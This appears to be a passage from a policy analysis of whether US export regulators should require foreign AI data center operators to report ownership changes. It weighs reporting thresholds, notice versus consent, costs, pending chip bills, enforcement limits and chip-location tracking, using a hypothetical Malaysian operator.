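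These regulators have more leverage than BIS. A television station needs its license every day it is on the air, so the FCC can punish a secret sale by revoking the license. DataCo needs BIS only when it wants more chips, and even then the exporter holds the license. A reporting duty would therefore have to give DataCo a reason to keep complying after it has its chips.

### Choices for AI chips

DataCo is the obvious candidate to report changes of owner, as long as BIS also makes each of its parent companies promise, as a condition of the license, to tell DataCo about any sale higher up the ownership chain. BIS could also require the new investor to sign DataCo's report, as buyers do in FCC applications, so that neither could blame the other for an omission. The exporter should pass on anything it learns, but it is a poor choice for the main duty because it may have no further contact with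 DataCo.

It makes more sense to define which ownership changes buyers must report by combining a percentage with a list of rights than by using a percentage alone. The list would include board seats, vetoes over the budget, options, loans that convert into shares, and a lender's right to take over after a default. A 50% threshold alone would miss most of the joint ventures that worry officials, and a 25% threshold would miss a small shareholder with a veto. A 5% threshold would catch more of these cases but also many passive investors.

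If chip buyers report a change of owner before it happens, BIS can ask questions while the parties still want something from the agency. Reporting afterwards is easier and suits changes that nobody plans, such as those caused by a death or a default. Requiring BIS's consent would give the agency the most power, but slow decisions would delay financing.

If DataCo changes owner, BIS could let it keep using the chips it has already installed, but stop new chips, spare parts and software that need BIS's permission until it has reviewed the new owner. BIS clearly has the power to do this. Ordering DataCo to switch off or sell its installed chips would be much harder to enforce, and BIS hasn't established that the sale of a company is a transfer of its chips. If BIS did order this, it would need to give DataCo time to comply. When the FCC revoked the authorization of China Telecom's American subsidiary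 in 2021, it gave the company 60 days to end its services.

**Who sees the reports?** Broadcasters' ownership reports are public, but BIS keeps license information confidential, and investors would be more willing to be named in a confidential report. A seller doesn't need the owners' names, because BIS could confirm before each shipment that the buyer's report is current and that BIS has no objection to the owners listed.

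**Which changes are too small to report?** The deleted data center version of the validated end-user program, which came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required operators to report certain owners' stakes of any size. Under the terms on CustomsMobile, an operator had to report every stake held by a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, including stakes that depended on a future event. It also had to report its debts to such companies, and any stakes or debts held by parties on two US lists.

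The exemption covered investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. In a company worth $2 billion, that meant only investments below 0.05%. The exemption also applied only to operators whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in an approved country, so a private company like DataCo would have had to report an investment of even one share.

A better exemption would cover internal reorganizations and ordinary stock market trades below the threshold, but add up each investor's purchases over time. Otherwise an investor could buy 4% three times without ever being reported. BIS could also limit the reporting duty to operators with more than 12 million TPP of chips, the figure it already uses for remote access, which would exempt companies with only a few servers.

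### A fund buys 12% of DataCo

Suppose DataCo has a license for 4,000 H100s and has received half of them. In August it agrees to issue 12 new shares to a Singapore investment fund, on top of its 88 existing shares, so the fund will own 12% of the company. The fund will also get one of five board seats and a veto over the annual budget. A Shanghai insurance company supplied 60% of the fund's money, so its indirect economic share in DataCo will be 0.60 × 0.12, or 7.2%.

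Under a strict design, any purchase of 5% or more needs BIS's consent, and BIS has 60 days to decide. DataCo applies in mid-August, names the fund, its manager and the insurer, and submits the draft shareholders' agreement. BIS might consent on condition that the fund gives up its veto. The October delivery and the money both have to wait. If the fund has promised its investors confidentiality, it may withdraw, leaving DataCo to find another investor. A Canadian pension fund that wanted the same 12% with no special rights would face the same wait, and BIS would gain almost nothing from the review.

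The strict design also has to specify how to trace the insurer. The fund holds 12%, so if BIS looked only for investors with an indirect economic share of at least 5%, it would find an insurer that supplied 60% of the fund's money (a 7.2% share) but miss one that supplied 40% (a 4.8% share). The security clearance form avoids this problem because the fund's 12% is enough to require details of everyone above it.

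Under a lenient design, DataCo must report within 30 days after someone reaches 25% of the shares or gains a majority of the votes, so it doesn't have to report this deal. The October chips arrive on time. BIS doesn't learn about the insurer or the veto unless the exporter hears of the deal and treats it as a material change under the existing duty to correct earlier statements. The fund could buy another 12% the next year, and DataCo still wouldn't have to report it.

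A compromise would apply stricter rules to the veto than to the shares. Because the fund gets a veto and a board seat, DataCo would have to notify BIS 30 days before the deal closes, and could go ahead if BIS raised no objection. The Canadian pension fund's purchase would need only a short report afterwards. If the insurer turned out to have more influence than a 7.2% stake would normally give it, BIS could hold the October delivery while DataCo kept running the first 2,000 chips. This would catch most of what the strict design catches with much less burden, but only if BIS read the notices within 30 days.

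### What lawmakers and others have proposed

As of December 5, 2026, Congress was close to passing new chip legislation, but published accounts of the bills describe no duty on foreign buyers to report new owners. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. Negotiators hadn't yet released the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the bill numbers.

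| Proposal | Status on December 5, 2026 | Duty to report a company's new owners? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Cleared for the defense bill, not law | None described, since it concerns the location of chips |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Cleared for the defense bill, not law | None described, since it restricts sales and remote access |
| MATCH Act (S. 4281 and H.R. 8170) | Cleared for the defense bill, not law | None described, since it concerns chipmaking equipment |
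| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683 and S. 3519) | Passed by the House only | None described, since it would extend BIS's powers to remote access |
| Defense contractor rule | Proposed in May 2026 | Yes, but only for contractors and subcontractors |
| BIS's approved data center terms | Removed on November 19, 2026 | Yes, for stakes and debts held by certain parties |

The Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring buyers to report a change of owner. The version introduced in May 2025 would have let the Commerce Department verify who owned exported chips and keep a record of where they were and who was using them. But if someone bought DataCo's parent, DataCo would still own the chips in its racks, so verifying their owner would not reveal the sale. According to Eastland, the version for the defense bill would make Commerce require a way to track the chips' location or monitor the inventory.

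Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act differ. Eastland writes that it would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent ban. Accounts also differ on how far the three bills had advanced. Lau and colleagues describe them as language that lawmakers were circulating in November, but The Korea Times reported on November 11 that the Senate's defense bill already contained them. The final text should settle both points.

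The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The most developed model for reporting ownership changes is a proposed rule for defense contractors. In May 2026 the Department of Defense proposed that companies with contracts above $5 million disclose their beneficial owners and update the information for the life of the contract. If foreign influence created a risk that a company could reduce, the company would have 90 days to reduce it. Contracts for commercial products would be exempt unless a senior official found a security risk. The comment period closed on July 6.

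Comments on BIS's remote access rule are still open. Morrison Foerster singled out two issues for companies to consider raising, the 12 million TPP threshold and the way BIS adds data centers together, and both concern use rather than ownership. The Semiconductor Industry Association had raised ownership changes a year earlier, in its comments on the Affiliates Rule. It asked BIS to explain how a seller should judge a change, and suggested using a certificate from the company, its corporate reports, its public statements and the terms of its contracts. This would help sellers weigh evidence but wouldn't require buyers to provide any without being asked.

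A 2023 working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, published by the Center for a New American Security, proposed a registry of advanced chips combined with random inspections. Like the Chip Security Act, the registry would track the chips from one holder to the next. It could also record each holder's ultimate owner, and the authorities would then have to keep that information up to date.

### Would it cost too much?

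The paperwork is cheap. The Department of Defense estimates that its foreign-interest form costs about $7.4 million, and that checking before each bid that the form is current adds $168,534 a year. It expects 7,548 companies to make two offers each, so each check costs about $11. It also assumes that about half of the 18,870 subcontractors in its estimate would have to update their information during a contract. That share is a guess, but it suggests that ownership and foreign ties change often enough to be worth tracking.

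These figures leave out the cost of restructuring a company to satisfy the government and the cost of waiting, which could be the larger expense for a data center operator. DayOne raised money in three large rounds between 2024 and 2026, and a 60-day review of each would have added six months of uncertainty in total. BIS's delays are another reason to prefer notice over consent. The industry association complained in October 2025 that its members had license applications worth billions of dollars pending. If a rule let deals proceed when BIS didn't answer in time, the government would bear the consequences of a slow review.

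Honest buyers might also object to reporting an investor with a 12% stake when the United States was prepared to allow direct sales to Chinese companies. Lau and colleagues report that, according to records released by a House committee chairman, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. The objection is fair as long as BIS licenses such sales. It is weaker for Blackwell chips, which the administration has not approved for China.

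### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Opponents of new controls often cite what happened with satellites. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under arms export rules argues that the decision led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts and advertise them as free of US rules. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

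The satellite case is a good warning about controls that make American goods troublesome for everyone. But an ownership report is a smaller burden than arms licensing, and a buyer with nothing to hide would have little reason to give up Nvidia's chips over it. Huawei's growth inside China is also weak evidence of how a Malaysian operator would react, since Chinese customers had been losing access to the best American chips for other reasons. Buyers are more likely to choose Chinese chips if their investors insist on secrecy or if they expect BIS to be slow, and some of these are the buyers BIS would least like to supply.

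### Can BIS reach foreign owners?

The United States has little authority over a person in Shanghai who buys an offshore company from another person there, and neither has promised BIS anything. But BIS doesn't need that authority if it can refuse chips to the company they own. Its licenses already include terms that govern what foreign recipients do later. For example, the January 2026 policy on H200s in the Federal Register requires the recipient to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A condition requiring the recipient to report changes of owner would work the same way.

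The legal basis for requiring reports is weaker for buyers who don't need a license, such as a Japanese operator with a Japanese parent. BIS would have to write a regulation to cover them, which could raise the same doubts about its authority as the remote access rule. The Remote Access Security Act might not help, because it would extend BIS's powers to remote access without mentioning the sale of shares. Congress could remove the doubt with a sentence or two of legislation.

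Host governments may not help BIS enforce a reporting rule. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, and the industry association points out that even allies generally lack an equivalent of the Entity List. BIS can collect reports without their help, because operators file them. Checking the reports is harder, because the best evidence is in registers and bank files that only local authorities can open.

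Some governments will cooperate when they see a benefit. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required 30 days' notice before anyone exports or transships American AI chips from its territory. That rule protects Malaysia's access to chips, but it covers shipments and not changes of owner, such as the sale of HoldCo. BIS's deleted data center program made approval for a single country depend on an agreement between the two governments. A future agreement could offer faster licenses in return for access to ownership registers.

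### What if the owners lie?

Lin could have Tan sign every report. One more form won't deter someone who has already hired a nominee, so a reporting duty will work worst against the people it is most important to catch.

A reporting requirement would still make a change of owner harder to hide. Lawyers, banks and outside investors in a large deal usually check whether the company has the approvals it needs, and few would close if a required notice were missing. Lin would need all of them to overlook the missing notice or go along with it. Prosecutors could also charge whoever signed a false report, as they could for a false declaration to a seller.

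Many changes of owner involve no deception. GDS announced DayOne's funding rounds to investors, and a lender that takes over a bankrupt operator has no reason to hide the change. BIS may miss such changes today because nobody has to report them. A reporting duty would work well for these cases and give BIS's investigators more time to pursue people like Lin.

### Should regulators follow the chips instead?

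Regulators could arguably ignore owners altogether. Export controls exist to keep computing power from certain users, and a Shanghai investor who collects dividends from a data center that stores Malaysian hospital records doesn't gain any computing power. Chips have serial numbers and physical locations, and officials can count them, whereas evidence of ownership comes from documents that owners write themselves. A regulator who knew where every chip was and who was using it might not need to know who owned the data center.

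Lawmakers have mostly taken this approach, and Nvidia has begun to. On November 30, 2026, according to Eastland, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' location for US government audits. The industry had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia, the industry's largest member, is requiring the software, though the software's reliability still depends on the operator running it.

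It is much harder to observe how chips are used than where they are. The operator keeps the customer accounts and the records of who ran what, and its owners appoint the people who keep them. If Lin took over DataCo, a log showing 4,000 chips working for a hospital would come from Lin's employees. BIS can better judge how far to trust the log if it knows who owns the operator.

A control on use also requires information about ownership, because the November 2026 limit depends on who owns a data center's customers, and a customer can be sold as easily as a data center. If a Chinese company buys a Singapore software firm that rents 1,000 H100s from DataCo, DataCo may exceed the limit without any change in its chips or contracts.

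The two approaches work best when findings from one prompt checks under the other. A report that HoldCo has a new owner could lead BIS to inspect DataCo's customer records within a few months, when new managers are most likely to change them. A sudden shift of computing power to one unfamiliar customer could lead BIS to ask whether DataCo has been sold. Location checks would run throughout and show whether the chips were still in Malaysia.
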